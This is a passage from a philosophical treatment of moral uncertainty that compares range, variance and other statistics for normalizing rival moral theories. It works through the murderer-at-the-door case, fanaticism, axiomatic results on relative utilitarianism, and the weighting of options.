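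The mirror images give a cleaner argument against max-mean and mean-min. Suppose one theory values option X at 0 and the other seven options at 1, while the second values X at 1 and the others at 0. The theories disagree only about X, so they ought to balance at equal credence. Under max-mean, the gap between X and the other options becomes 8 in the first theory and 8/7 in the second, so a decision-maker would have to reject X unless her credence in the second theory were above 7/8. Mean-min swaps the two gaps, so she would have to choose X unless her credence in the first theory were above 7/8.

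Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both statistics on these grounds unless there is a reason to treat rare disasters and rare triumphs differently, and they see none. Even someone who cares more about avoiding disasters would have trouble defending max-mean. If disasters matter more, a moral theory can reflect this in the values it gives them, so a scaling rule that adds further weight would count the same consideration twice.

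The other four statistics treat mirror images alike. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that intuition doesn't settle which of variance, median deviation and mean difference gives the right results for the four shapes. The table's numbers are consistent with this. It is hard to judge whether a theory with one bad option should have a gap of 3 when the outlier theory has 4, as under variance, or whether the gaps should be equal. But they think the cases count against range, and they support this with a more dramatic example.

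### The murderer at the door

A murderer comes to a woman's door looking for her family, and she can save them by lying. She has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% credence in a bounded form of utilitarianism, on which nothing is better than ten billion happy lives and nothing is worse than ten billion lives of agony. MacAskill and colleagues suppose that the two theories have no common unit, and they compute the range over every decision she might face.

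If a life of agony is as far below zero as a happy life is above it, the utilitarian range is 20 billion lives. The ban has only two levels, so violating it uses up the theory's whole range. Range normalization then makes one lie as bad, on the ban, as the fall from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony is on the utilitarian theory. With four lives at stake, the expected gain from lying is

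$$0.99\times\frac{4}{20{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0000000002,$$

and the expected loss is 0.01. She may not lie. At 1% credence in the ban she could lie only to save more than about 202 million people. MacAskill and colleagues add that she still may not lie for her family if her credence in the ban is 0.000001%, and at that level it would take more than 200 lives to justify the lie. They find this incredible, and it's hard to disagree. The person is all but certain that she ought to save her family, and the range rule tells her to let them die.

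The problem largely remains even if the theory treats lying as less bad than genocide, as most people who believe in strict prohibitions do. At 1% credence in this graded theory, range normalization still forbids the lie unless lying accounts for less than about one fifty-millionth of the distance between the theory's best and worst options.

The example is an objection only to equalizing ranges across all decisions, whereas Lockhart equalized them within a single decision. The decision here has two options, so his method gives each theory a gap of 1 between them, and the woman should lie because 99% is more than 1%. All six statistics give this answer when computed over those two options alone.

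Computed in that way, equal variance does reduce the power of a two-level theory compared with an outlier theory, as MacAskill and colleagues wanted. Whether it reduces it enough to permit the lie depends on two numbers that the case leaves open. One is $q$, the share of all options that violate the ban. The other is $\sigma$, the standard deviation of utilitarian value across all options, measured in lives. A theory that gives a share $q$ of the options 0 and the rest 1 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. If $p$ is the woman's credence in the ban and $L$ is the number of lives at stake, she may lie only when

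$$(1-p)\,\frac{L}{\sigma}>\frac{p}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \sigma<\frac{1-p}{p}\,L\,\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

With $p=0.01$, four lives at stake and half of all options violating the ban, $\sigma$ must be below about 198 lives. If only 1% of options violate the ban, it must be below about 39, because scaling makes each violation larger when violations are rarer.

Those limits are low for a theory whose values run from minus ten billion to plus ten billion. If utilitarian values were spread evenly between the bounds, $\sigma$ would be about 5.8 billion, and with half of all options violating the ban, she could lie only to save more than about 117 million people, which is hardly better than the 202 million under range normalization. A few exceptions can keep $\sigma$ large even if most options lie close together, far from either bound, as the usual defense of variance assumes.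 Suppose one option in a million saves a million lives and the rest make no difference to anyone. The standard deviation is then about 1,000 lives, and the woman may not lie to save her family of four.

The median deviation is much less sensitive to rare extremes. In the same example, the average distance from the median is one life, and the verdict that she may lie wins by a wide margin. But the median deviation also gives more influence to a prohibition that few options violate. If 1% of options violate the ban, the scaled gap between violating and respecting it is about 10 under variance, about 50 under the mean difference and 100 under the median deviation.

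So the murderer case is strong evidence against equalizing ranges across all decisions, but much weaker evidence for variance. It supports variance only if utilitarian values vary by fewer than a couple of hundred lives across the options that count, which depends on how much weight the rare, momentous options get.

### What can be said for the range

Range ignores duplicate options and, more generally, the number of options between the best and the worst. The eight-option table does not show this advantage. If we remove five of the six middling options from the outlier theory, the scaled gap under variance falls from 4 to about 2.4, although the theory's view of the remaining options has not changed. The gap under range stays at 1. Anyone who thinks the number of middling options is an accident of how someone wrote the list has a reason to prefer a statistic that doesn't depend on it.

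Economists call the rule that scales everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 and then adds them up "relative utilitarianism". Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, start from the axioms of Arrow's impossibility theorem. One of these, independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that society's ranking of two alternatives may depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow showed that no reasonable rule satisfies all his axioms. Dhillon and Mertens weaken them, chiefly by dropping the part of independence that stops society's ranking from responding to changes in how intensely people prefer one alternative to another. For preferences over lotteries, relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened axioms.

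Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation that shows more clearly what each axiom contributes. They start from John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that if the preferences of individuals and society all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and society agrees whenever all the individuals do, then society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones. We can write each individual's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and each weight could depend on everyone's preferences. Börgers and Choo determine the weights in three steps.

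1. Separability says that the rate at which society trades one person's chance of her best alternative against another's depends only on those two people's preferences. Each person's weight can then depend only on her own preferences. This excludes, for example, a rule that gives extra weight to people whose tastes are unusual.
2. Invariance concerns redundant alternatives, which everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the other alternatives. If people change their minds only about which lotteries these are, the rate of exchange must stay the same. Given a wide enough variety of possible preferences, it follows that a person's weight can't depend on her preferences at all, so society may not discount people for what it considers bad taste.
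3. Anonymity says that society treats everyone alike, which makes the weights equal.

Variance normalization fails the second step. Suppose a theory values three options at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the middle option is redundant, in that it is no better than a gamble on the other two. If the theory valued that option at 0.9 instead, its standard deviation would rise from about 0.41 to about 0.45, and the scaled gap between the other two options would shrink from about 2.4 to 2.2. The theory's preference between those two would lose influence because of the value it assigns to the third. Range normalization would leave the gap unchanged.

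Invariance is much weaker than Arrow's independence, which relative utilitarianism violates. As Börgers and Choo note, Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when all preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A normalization that respects unanimity and makes nobody a dictator must therefore sometimes let the ranking of two options depend on what the other options are. This is a sound objection to range normalization, but it applies to every rival too.

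Several other axiomatizations exist. *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon, 1995) combines anonymity and a weak form of independence with an axiom about groups of different sizes. Börgers and Choo later found errors in the published version of the argument, and it is not known whether they can be repaired. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) relies on an axiom called independence of redundant acts, which resembles invariance but applies to acts with uncertain results.

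Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, measure the strength of someone's preference by probabilities. If she finds one lottery as good as a 70% chance of her best outcome (and otherwise her worst), and another as good as a 40% chance, her preference for the first over the second has strength 0.3. Their impartiality axiom says that if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, society must be indifferent too. Together with Harsanyi's axioms, this axiom makes all the weights equal.

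These theorems support range normalization only as far as their axioms are plausible for moral theories. Börgers and Choo describe their project as finding out what a planner's choices reveal about how she compares people, and they say the normative plausibility of their axioms is irrelevant to it. Karni and Weymark's measure treats people as having equal capacities for well-being whether or not they do, and they regard this as an ethical judgment. Many people find that judgment attractive for citizens. Applied to theories, it means that the step from worst to best matters equally on each theory, and anyone who objects to the murderer case is rejecting this assumption.

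Invariance is the axiom most worth defending here, because a decision-maker can always add options by flipping coins between the ones she already has, and it seems odd that this should change how much influence each theory has. A supporter of variance can answer that influence depends on the decisions a person really faces. If nearly all of them are between options that a theory ranks near the middle, a rule based only on the extremes will give that theory very little influence. Both arguments have merit, and which is more persuasive depends partly on whether the list of options reflects anything real.

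Range normalization is sensitive to one kind of irrelevant option. Adding or deleting dominated alternatives can change the result under the zero-one rule, as Arrow noticed in 1951 and *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) also points out.

| Option | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 |
| R | −1 | 0 |

If only P and Q are available, P wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Option R is worse than Q on both theories, so nobody would choose it. But adding R doubles the range of T1, which halves P's advantage over Q on T1 from 1 to 0.5. The weighted advantage is now 0.3 for P and 0.4 for Q, so Q wins. Equal variance gives the same reversal in this example, so the problem is no reason to switch from range to variance. *Quantifying Inefficiency* avoids the reversal by setting each person's 0 and 1 over the Pareto frontier alone, which excludes dominated options such as R. The same fix would work for moral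 theories, at least within a single decision.

A more basic difficulty is that some theories have no range. Classical utilitarianism puts no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, so across all possible options there is no best or worst for the range rule to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a serious drawback and notes that variance can handle at least some unbounded theories. For instance, if half of all options save one life, a quarter save two, an eighth save three and so on, there is no best option, but the variance in lives saved is 2.

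Variance also has a limitation: it can be infinite even when the mean is finite. For example, if the share of options that save $k$ lives is proportional to $1/k^3$, the average option saves about 1.4 lives, but the variance is infinite because the squared values of the rare large rescues have a divergent sum. The median deviation and the mean difference are still finite, since they need only a finite mean.

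## Two arguments that equal variance gives theories equal influence

Intuitions about cases do not decide between variance, the median deviation and the mean difference. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues instead give the principle of equal say an exact meaning and work out which statistic satisfies it. They offer two meanings and argue for variance under both. The proofs come from an unpublished manuscript by Cotton-Barratt, though *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2014) had already devoted a chapter to "variance voting". The proofs will not persuade anyone who doubts the principle, and there are serious reasons to doubt it.

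### When the unit overrides the credences

The reason for giving theories equal influence is neutrality. If someone is nearly certain of a moral theory, be it utilitarianism or a form of virtue ethics, a rule for acting under moral uncertainty should not generally require her to do things that are very bad on that theory. With a careless choice of unit, the rule can meet this condition for one theory but not for another.

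In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden quantifies this for average and total utilitarianism. In his version of the population case from the opening section, an agent can increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If the theories agree about worlds with one person, she should go ahead unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident in average utilitarianism, a result Hedden calls crazy.

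Suppose the theories agree about worlds of $N$ people instead, which means multiplying average happiness by $N$. If average happiness is currently $x$, the total view counts the change as a gain of $6\text{ billion}\times x$ and the average view counts it as a loss of $Nx/2$. The agent should refuse only if her credence in the average view is above

$$\frac{6\text{ billion}}{6\text{ billion}+N/2}.$$

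| Size of the world on which the theories agree | Credence in the average view needed to refuse |
|---|---|
| 1 person | 99.9999999916% |
| 6 billion | 66.7% |
| 12 billion | 50% |
| 24 billion | 33.3% |
| 1 trillion | 1.2% |

Even the two most ordinary choices of unit give different results. If we match the theories at the population before the change, refusing the change requires two-thirds credence in the theory that opposes it, but if we match them at the population afterward, the required credence is one third. Every choice of unit determines how large a population increase must be for the total view to prevail, and Hedden objects that neither theory provides a basis for setting that threshold.

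Equal variance also sets $N$ to the standard deviation of total happiness across the agent's options divided by the standard deviation of average happiness. If those are 3 billion units and 0.25 units, $N$ is 12 billion and the theories tie at equal credence. This gives a reason for the crossover point, though that point depends on which options we count.

In the more extreme problem, fanaticism, a theory with almost no credence controls a decision because it makes the stakes enormous. The near-absolutist view from the opening section, which forbids lying for anything less than the equivalent of $10^{100}$ lives, controlled the decision with a credence of 0.0001%. Equal variance nearly eliminates its power. If half of all options involve a lie, lying is 2 standard deviations worse than not lying on the near-absolutist view, which lowers the expected value of lying by 2 millionths of a standard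 deviation. Even if utilitarian values are spread evenly between plus and minus ten billion lives, the agent may lie to save more than about 11,500 people. If the standard deviation on the utilitarian view is 1,000 lives, she may lie to save one.

Chebyshev's inequality, which restricts how much of a distribution can lie far from its mean, also limits how often a fanatical theory can win. It implies that two options drawn independently at random differ by $g$ or more standard deviations at most $2/g^2$ of the time. A theory with a credence of one in a million needs a gap of about 10,000 standard deviations to overturn a preference of 0.01 standard deviations on the theory that has the rest of the credence, so it can do this for at most one pair of options in fifty million. This safeguard does not cover preferences much smaller than 0.01 standard deviations, and a theory whose variance comes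 mainly from a few momentous options may have many of those.

### Can we be unfair to a theory?

One reply is that we owe fairness to people, not to theories. Someone might be "unfair" to Kantianism by giving it less credence than the arguments for it deserve. But if her credence is right and Kantianism is outweighed because more is at stake according to another theory, nobody has been treated unfairly. Some theories may have higher stakes than others, and a rule that gives them equal influence would then misrepresent them.

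Hedden makes the point against Lockhart's rule, which equalizes ranges within each decision. Suppose we could create ten billion people on another planet, each less happy than the average person on Earth by the discomfort of a hangnail. On the total view, this adds ten billion good lives. On the average view, it lowers average happiness by a little more than half that discomfort. Lockhart's rule requires the two theories to have equal stakes here. Hedden sees no intuitive support for insisting that the stakes are equal, though he doesn't claim that they are higher on the total view, since he denies that such comparisons are possible. The example doesn't apply to rules that equalize a statistic across all decisions, because those rules let the stakes vary from one decision to the next.

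His other example, a near-nihilist theory on which no act is much better than any other, still counts against them. As with Meursault's shrinking morality, normalization would stretch the theory's values until their spread matched utilitarianism's. This would also block Ross's argument that we may treat low-stakes theories as false when we deliberate, because they hardly affect which option has the highest expected value.

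MacAskill and colleagues accept the reply as an objection to using a statistic to discover how theories compare, but they think it fails when theories are incomparable. If there is no fact about how the stakes on two theories compare, no one can object that a rule has suppressed the higher-stakes theory. This seems right, and it suggests that "fairness" is a misleading name for the principle. An arbitrary unit has the same effect on a decision as extra credence, so giving theories equal influence keeps someone from acting on confidence she does not have.

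This defense works for average and total utilitarianism if they have no common unit. It gives less support to the argument from fanaticism, because the near-absolutist and the utilitarian seem to share a unit, the value of a life. Normalizing their theories would then override an existing comparison.

MacAskill and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that fanaticism calls for a special remedy. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain of utilitarianism but has a slight credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. That credence, however slight, makes the expected choice-worthiness of lying minus infinity. Ross suggested either accepting this result or denying that Doug should have more than an infinitesimal credence in such a theory. MacAskill and colleagues reject both. Zero credence would mean that no evidence could ever change Doug's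 mind, and even an infinitesimal credence seems overconfident when Kant and Anscombe, on some readings, held absolutist views. Accepting the result doesn't help, because Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. Each option is then infinitely wrong on some theory in which he has credence, so MEC can't rank them.

Their main answer is that ordinary uncertainty raises the same problem. Doug should have some credence that an infinitely good heaven exists and admits only churchgoers, and the right response to that possibility is probably also the right response to absolutism. But nobody proposes to rescale hypotheses about heaven until each has the same variance. If the two problems have the same solution, fanaticism gives little support for giving theories equal influence. Equal variance also couldn't handle Doug's absolutism as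 described, since a theory with infinite values has no finite variance to equalize.

A different remedy uses Doug's uncertainty about how the theories compare. He could match them on the wrongness of lying instead of the value of a life. On the absolutist theory, lying would still matter infinitely more than saving lives, but on the utilitarian theory, saving ten lives would now outweigh an absolute wrong many times over. On MacAskill and colleagues' figures, Doug should lie as long as his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. They admit that matching the theories on the value of a life is more intuitive, but Doug only needs to think the alternative has a small chance of being right.

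The case for giving theories equal influence is strongest when they have no common unit. Even then, we need to specify what they should have equal amounts of.

### Influence as distance from indifference

A theory on which all options are equally choice-worthy never affects a decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such a theory uniform. If we multiply any other theory's values by 0.1, then by 0.01 and so on, it approaches a uniform theory and its influence fades. They therefore measure a theory's influence by how far its values are from those of the nearest uniform theory. Giving theories equal influence then means putting each one at the same distance from its nearest uniform theory.

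With only two options, A and B, we can plot a theory as a point on a graph, with the value of A on the horizontal axis and the value of B on the vertical axis. The uniform theories, which give A and B equal value, form a diagonal line. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the points $(-4,1)$, $(3,4)$ and $(4,1)$.

| Theory | Value of A | Value of B | Nearest uniform value | Distance | Standard deviation |
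|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | −4 | 1 | −1.5 | 3.54 | 2.5 |
| T2 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| T3 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.12 | 1.5 |

To equalize the distances, we can divide each theory's values by its standard deviation, which puts A and B two units apart on all three theories. Suppose an agent has 40% credence in T1, 5% in T2 and 55% in T3. On the original numbers, B wins because its expected advantage is $0.4\times5+0.05\times1-0.55\times3=0.4$. After normalization, A wins because the only theory that favors it has 55% of the credence. Every statistic from the previous section gives this answer when there are two options, so the argument can distinguish between the statistics only when there are three or more options.

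For $n$ options with values $v_1,\dots,v_n$ and mean $m$, we need the uniform value $c$ that is closest to the theory. Squaring the differences and adding them up gives

$$\sum_i (v_i-c)^2=\sum_i (v_i-m)^2+n(m-c)^2.$$

The last term is zero when $c=m$ and positive otherwise, so the nearest uniform theory assigns every option the mean value. The distance to it is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i-m)^2}=\sqrt{n}\,\sigma,$$

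where $\sigma$ is the usual standard deviation. Theories are equally far from uniform exactly when they have equal variance.

In their appendix, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues equate the distance with the standard deviation, leaving out the factor of $\sqrt n$. The table shows this factor, which is $\sqrt2$ for two options. The omission is harmless within one decision, where $n$ is the same for every theory, but it matters across decisions of different sizes. A decision with a hundred options contributes fifty times as much squared distance as a decision with two options and the same variance. Weighting the squared differences, with weights that sum to one, removes the discrepancy because the distance then equals the weighted standard deviation exactly.

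A more serious question is why we should square the differences at all. Squaring them, adding them and taking the square root gives the ordinary, Euclidean distance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that two other kinds of distance lead to rival statistics.

| Distance | How it combines differences over options | Nearest uniform value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell^1$ | Adds them | The median | $n$ times the median deviation |
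| $\ell^2$ (Euclidean) | Adds squares and takes the root | The mean | $\sqrt n$ times the standard deviation |
| $\ell^\infty$ | Takes the largest | Halfway between best and worst | Half the range |

Suppose one theory values four options at 0, 5, 5 and 10, and another values them at 0, 0, 10 and 10. The second is twice as far from uniform as the first by $\ell^1$ distance, about 1.4 times as far by Euclidean distance, and equally far by $\ell^\infty$ distance. All three distances rule out max-mean and mean-min, because negating all of a theory's values doesn't change its distance from uniform.

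In the book, MacAskill and colleagues present variance as the only normalization that gives theories equal say, on this understanding of influence. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* is more cautious, following a referee's comment. It concedes that Euclidean distance is not obviously correct and that there is an infinite family of alternatives. Its argument for Euclidean distance is that Euclidean space is isotropic, meaning it treats all directions equally. The paper leaves open whether this is more than a matter of mathematical taste.

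I don't put much weight on isotropy. All three distances already treat all options alike. Euclidean distance also stays the same when we rotate the axes, so "A plus B" and "A minus B", suitably scaled, would serve as axes just as well as A and B. But nobody can choose "A minus B", and it's unclear why a measure of influence should stay the same under such rotations.

The geometric argument also rules out fewer statistics than it seems to. For any statistic $S$ that is zero only for uniform theories, scales with a theory's values, is the same for a theory and its mirror image, and satisfies the triangle inequality, we can define the distance between two theories $u$ and $v$ as $S(u-v)$ plus the difference between their means. The nearest uniform theory to $v$ is then the one at its mean, and the distance to it is $S(v)$. The mean difference, range, standard deviation and median deviation all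 meet these conditions, so someone who already prefers one of them can find a distance to match.

A better reason to square comes from looking at pairs of options. For any theory,

$$\sum_i (v_i-m)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i<j}(v_i-v_j)^2,$$

so squared Euclidean distance adds up a theory's squared gaps over all the pairs it could help to decide. If a theory values one of four options at 1 and the others at 0, it has a preference in three of the six pairs. If it values two at 1 and two at 0, it has a preference in four. Their squared distances from uniform are 3/4 and 1, which is the same proportion. But this doesn't explain why a gap that is twice as large should count four times as much.

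### Influence as the expected gain from extra credence

The other derivation does explain it, and MacAskill and colleagues find it the more compelling of the two. Voting theorists measure a voter's power by the chance that her vote will decide an election, assuming that all the ways other people could vote are equally likely. Theories have credences instead of single votes, but if credences came in multiples of 1%, we could treat each theory as a bloc of voters in an electorate of a hundred. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues let the electorate grow without limit and ask what effect the first tiny amount of credence in a theory has.

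They also account for how much a changed decision matters. On utilitarianism, whether a million people die matters far more than whether someone pricks another person with a pin, so a chance to decide whether the million die is worth more. They therefore multiply the chance of changing a decision by the improvement, as measured by the theory that gained the credence.

Let $S$ be the expected values of the agent's options under the rest of her credence, and let $T$ be their values under the theory in question.

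1. Adding a small credence $p$ in the theory changes the values from $S$ to $(1-p)S+pT$.
2. Suppose A is better than B by $d$ according to $T$, and B is currently ahead. A overtakes B only if B's lead is smaller than $pd/(1-p)$, which is roughly $pd$.
3. If all small leads are about equally likely, the chance that B's lead is that small is proportional to $d$.
4. When A does overtake B, the improvement according to $T$ is $d$. The expected gain is the chance times the improvement, so it is proportional to $d^2$.
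5. With more than two options, the extra credence might matter to a near tie between three of them, but the chance of that is of order $p^2$ and vanishes as $p$ shrinks. It is enough to add up $d^2$ over all pairs, and that sum is proportional to the variance.

Suppose, for example, that B's lead is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, and the agent adds a credence of one in a thousand in the theory. If A is better by 2 according to the theory, the chance that the decision changes is about 1 in 10,000 and the expected gain is 0.0002. If A is better by 6, the chance and the improvement are both three times as large, so the expected gain is nine times as large, at 0.0018.

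Without step 4, we count changed decisions but ignore how much each one matters. The chances then add up to the sum of the gaps themselves, so the statistic to equalize is the mean absolute difference.

Step 4 has a circularity. A theory's values have no fixed unit, so we can't say how large an improvement is until we have normalized the theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues resolve this by requiring improvements to be measured on the same scale that the agent uses to choose. Multiplying a theory's values by $k$ then multiplies both the chance of a changed decision and the size of the improvement by $k$, so the expected gain becomes $k^2\sigma^2$ times a constant. The gain is equal for all theories only if $k$ is proportional to $1/\sigma$. Other answers are possible without the requirement. For example, an agent who measured improvements as fractions of each theory's range $R$ would have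 to set $k$ proportional to $R/\sigma^2$, which is neither range nor variance normalization.

The requirement is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that the theories gain equally, because they gain equally only in the units that the rule itself supplies. If they had no common unit to begin with, which is the case where MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance, "equally" has no further meaning. Counting changed decisions avoids this problem, because nobody has to compare an improvement on one theory with an improvement on another. That seems to me an advantage of the mean difference. But the mean difference ignores which of the decisions changed in a theory's favour matter more according to that theory, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it more natural to use that information. For the eight-option theories in the previous section, the choice between variance and the mean difference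 affects influence relative to the two-level theory by about 15% for the outlier theory and about 50% for a theory with a single exceptional option.

### What the proof assumes

Ordinary measures of voting power assume that a voter knows nothing about how other people will vote. If she lives in a district where one party always wins by a landslide, her actual chance of deciding the election is close to zero. The proof likewise assumes that an agent doesn't yet know how the other theories she has credence in will value her options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues need five assumptions.

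- **Smoothness.** The probability distribution of $S$ has no lumps or jumps. If the rest of her credence were certain to be indifferent between all options, even the tiniest credence in a theory with a preference would decide everything, and there would be no meaningful rate of gain.
- **Boundedness.** The expected effect of a sliver of credence, averaged over all the decisions she might face, is finite. It could be finite in each decision and still add up like $1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots$, which grows without limit.
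- **Symmetry.** Swapping the labels of the options leaves all the probabilities unchanged.
- **Full coverage.** Almost every combination of values has a nonzero probability density, so close contests can happen.
- **Independence.** The chance that an option appears in a decision does not depend on which other options appear.

The argument relies mostly on symmetry between the options. The published proof mistakenly multiplies the chance that B is in the lead by the chance that A overtakes it, as if these were independent. With two options this gives half the correct answer, since A can overtake B only when B is ahead. The result still holds if the options are symmetric, because the error then changes only a constant that is the same for every pair of options.

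Equal variance no longer gives equal gains if some pairs of options are more likely than others to be in a close contest for first place. Suppose there are three options, and the rest of the agent's credence is usually divided between A and B and seldom favors C. A close contest between A and B might then be ten times as likely as one between C and either of them. One theory values A, B and C at 2, 0 and 1, and another values them at 0, 1 and 2, so the two have the same variance. But with the squared gap between A and B multiplied by ten, the squared gaps between pairs add up to $40+1+1=42$ for the first theory and $10+4+1=15$ for the second. The first therefore gains 2.8 times as much from the same small amount of credence.

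Giving C a tenth of the weight of A or B when we compute the variance would restore equality. With three options, some set of weights always does this. With four options there are six pairs and only four weights, so in general no weighting makes the variance track expected gain exactly.

The proof also fails when theories are correlated, because step 3 treats B's lead as unrelated to what the theory implies about A and B. Suppose the theories tend to agree, so that A's lead over B on the rest of her credence is normally distributed with a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of 1. A close contest is much less likely when $d$ is large. The density at a tie is 0.242 for a gap of 1 and 0.0044 for a gap of 3. According to the proof, the larger gap should yield nine times the expected gain of the smaller one, but it yields about a sixth as much. The result is the same if the other theories tend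 to favor B by the same margin.

Correlated theories also combine into blocs. Suppose an agent has 30% credence in each of two theories and 40% in a third, all with a standard deviation of 1. If the first two are uncorrelated, their combined contribution to expected value has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2}\approx0.42$, close to the third theory's 0.4. If they are identical, it is 0.6. The agent then sides with the first two whenever they disagree with the third about which of two options is better and the difference in value is equally large on each theory. Slightly more credence in the third theory would not change any of these choices. This isn't obviously wrong, since the agent has 60% credence in what the first two theories share, but it means that equal variance has not given the three theories equal influence over what she does.

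I think the most troubling consequence concerns options that every theory condemns. Suppose 10% of the available options are atrocities and the rest are ordinary. Each of two theories values half of the ordinary options at 1 and half at −1, but one values an atrocity at −20 and the other at −4. Neither theory would ever lead the agent to commit an atrocity. The standard deviations are about 6.1 and 1.5, so after normalization the gap between a good and a bad ordinary option is about 0.33 on the first theory and 1.31 on the second. The second theory therefore has about four times as much influence over every ordinary decision, only because it condemns atrocities less severely. Equalizing the ranges instead of the variances raises the ratio slightly, to 4.2.

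## Weighting the options and grouping the theories

When atrocities made up 10% of the options, the theory that condemned them less severely had about four times as much influence over ordinary decisions as the other theory. If atrocities made up only 1% of the options, that theory would have about twice as much. Only the mix of options differs between the two cases. So anyone computing a variance first has to decide how much each option counts. If some of her theories share a unit, or only rank options, she also has to decide which values go into the calculation.

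### Two ways of doing the same thing

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with four options and two theories.

| Option | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Both theories have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54, so they need no rescaling. Suppose the agent then realizes that there are two morally equivalent ways of doing D. If she lists them as separate options, the variance rises to 59.2 on T1 and 66.2 on T2. To make the variances equal again, she has to shrink T2's values by about 5% relative to T1's.

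That can change her decision. With 39% credence in T1, D beats A on the original list by 13.42 to 13.12. On the longer list, after she divides each theory's values by its standard deviation, A beats D by 1.66 to 1.65, because the list counts two ways of doing D as separate options.

Copying A has the opposite effect. The variances become 53.4 and 43.2, which increases T2's influence, and an agent with 41% credence in T1 switches from A to D. In this example, A and D each do worse when the agent lists them twice. The effect is small. Without copies, A overtakes D at 40% credence in T1, and even a million copies of D would lower that threshold only to about 37%. But it is hard to see why the number of copies should matter at all.

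MacAskill and colleagues solve the problem with a measure over options, which gives each option a weight so that the weights sum to one. The mean and variance become

$$m=\sum_i w_i v_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_i w_i\,(v_i-m)^2,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of option $i$ and $v_i$ is its value. If A, B, C and D each have a weight of 1/4, the two versions of D get 1/8 each. T1's variance is then

$$\tfrac14(64+36+16)+\tfrac18(100)+\tfrac18(100)=54,$$

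and T2's is

$$\tfrac14(0+36+36)+\tfrac18(144)+\tfrac18(144)=54.$$

Any other division of D's quarter gives the same result. A measure can also cover infinitely many options, because weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum.

The measure ensures that splitting an option makes no difference, but it doesn't determine what weight the option should have had before the split. An agent who started with the five-option list and gave each entry a weight of one fifth would give D two fifths after merging its two versions, and would get the variances of 59.2 and 66.2. With 39% credence in T1 and equal weights for A, B and C, D wins if its weight is below about 35%, and A wins if D's weight is above that.

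### Where the weights come from

The obvious starting point is to weight all options equally, as the geometric argument for variance does. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that this argument covers only finitely many options with symmetric weights. But equal weights bring back the problem of duplicates, because the number of options depends on how finely someone describes them. Equal weights are also impossible over an infinite list of options, because they would add up to either zero or infinity rather than one.

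When options vary continuously, there are several ways to weight them equally. Suppose someone can give any amount from £1 to £10,000 to charity and has equal credence in two theories. On the first, a gift's value is proportional to its size. The second forbids gifts of more than £100 because her family has first claim on her money. If she gives every pound the same weight, only 1% of the weight is on permitted gifts, and breaking the rule is as bad as £29,000 of giving is good, so she should give £100. If she instead gives every tenfold increase the same weight, so that gifts of £1 to £10 count as much as gifts of £1,000 to £10,000, breaking the rule is only as bad as about £4,100 of giving is good, so she should give the full £10,000.

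Another source of weights is the agent's own credences about which options she will face. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* considers this but raises the objection that the scale would change as she makes decisions and learns about the world. Suppose she has some credence in a ban on lying and expects 1% of her options to involve a lie. The gap between lying and not lying is then about 10 standard deviations. If she becomes a diplomat and expects a quarter of her options to involve a lie, the gap falls to 2.3, and the ban loses more than three quarters of its influence.

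She may also make choices that she knows she will regret. Suppose she can lie to get a transfer from the embassy to an archive, where she will almost never have occasion to lie. The lie may be worth telling while the gap is 2.3, even though she knows that the gap will be 10 after the move and that she will then wish she had not lied.

The paper itself proposes using her fundamental priors, the credences she would have about her options before taking any evidence into account. Because these never change, the scale doesn't either. Subjective Bayesians think rationality leaves people free to start from different priors, so for them the measure is simply a psychological fact about her. Objective Bayesians think there are correct priors, or at least limits on them, which makes the measure partly a matter of what rationality requires. On either view, it is unclear how a person could find out what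 her priors are, and they may give great weight to decisions that nobody in her position will ever face.

Priors also differ between people, which seems to be a problem for applying the method to utilities. The paper argues that anyone combining the preferences of people who disagree about probabilities already has to settle on a single set of credences. Otherwise, as the philosopher John Broome pointed out, the group's preferences can't always be both coherent and consistent with unanimous individual preferences. An agent weighing moral theories has only her own priors to consider.

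Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, doubts that anyone can define a principled and general measure without implausible practical results, and nobody has yet shown that he is wrong. An agent can still try several weightings she finds defensible and check whether they favor the same option. They favor different options for the gift to charity, and equal variance alone doesn't determine how much she should give.

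### Theories with no upper or lower limit

Theories such as total utilitarianism have no range across all possible options, and their max-mean and mean-min are undefined for the same reason. Given a measure over the options, these theories can still have a variance if extreme options are rare enough, which MacAskill and colleagues count in favor of variance normalization.

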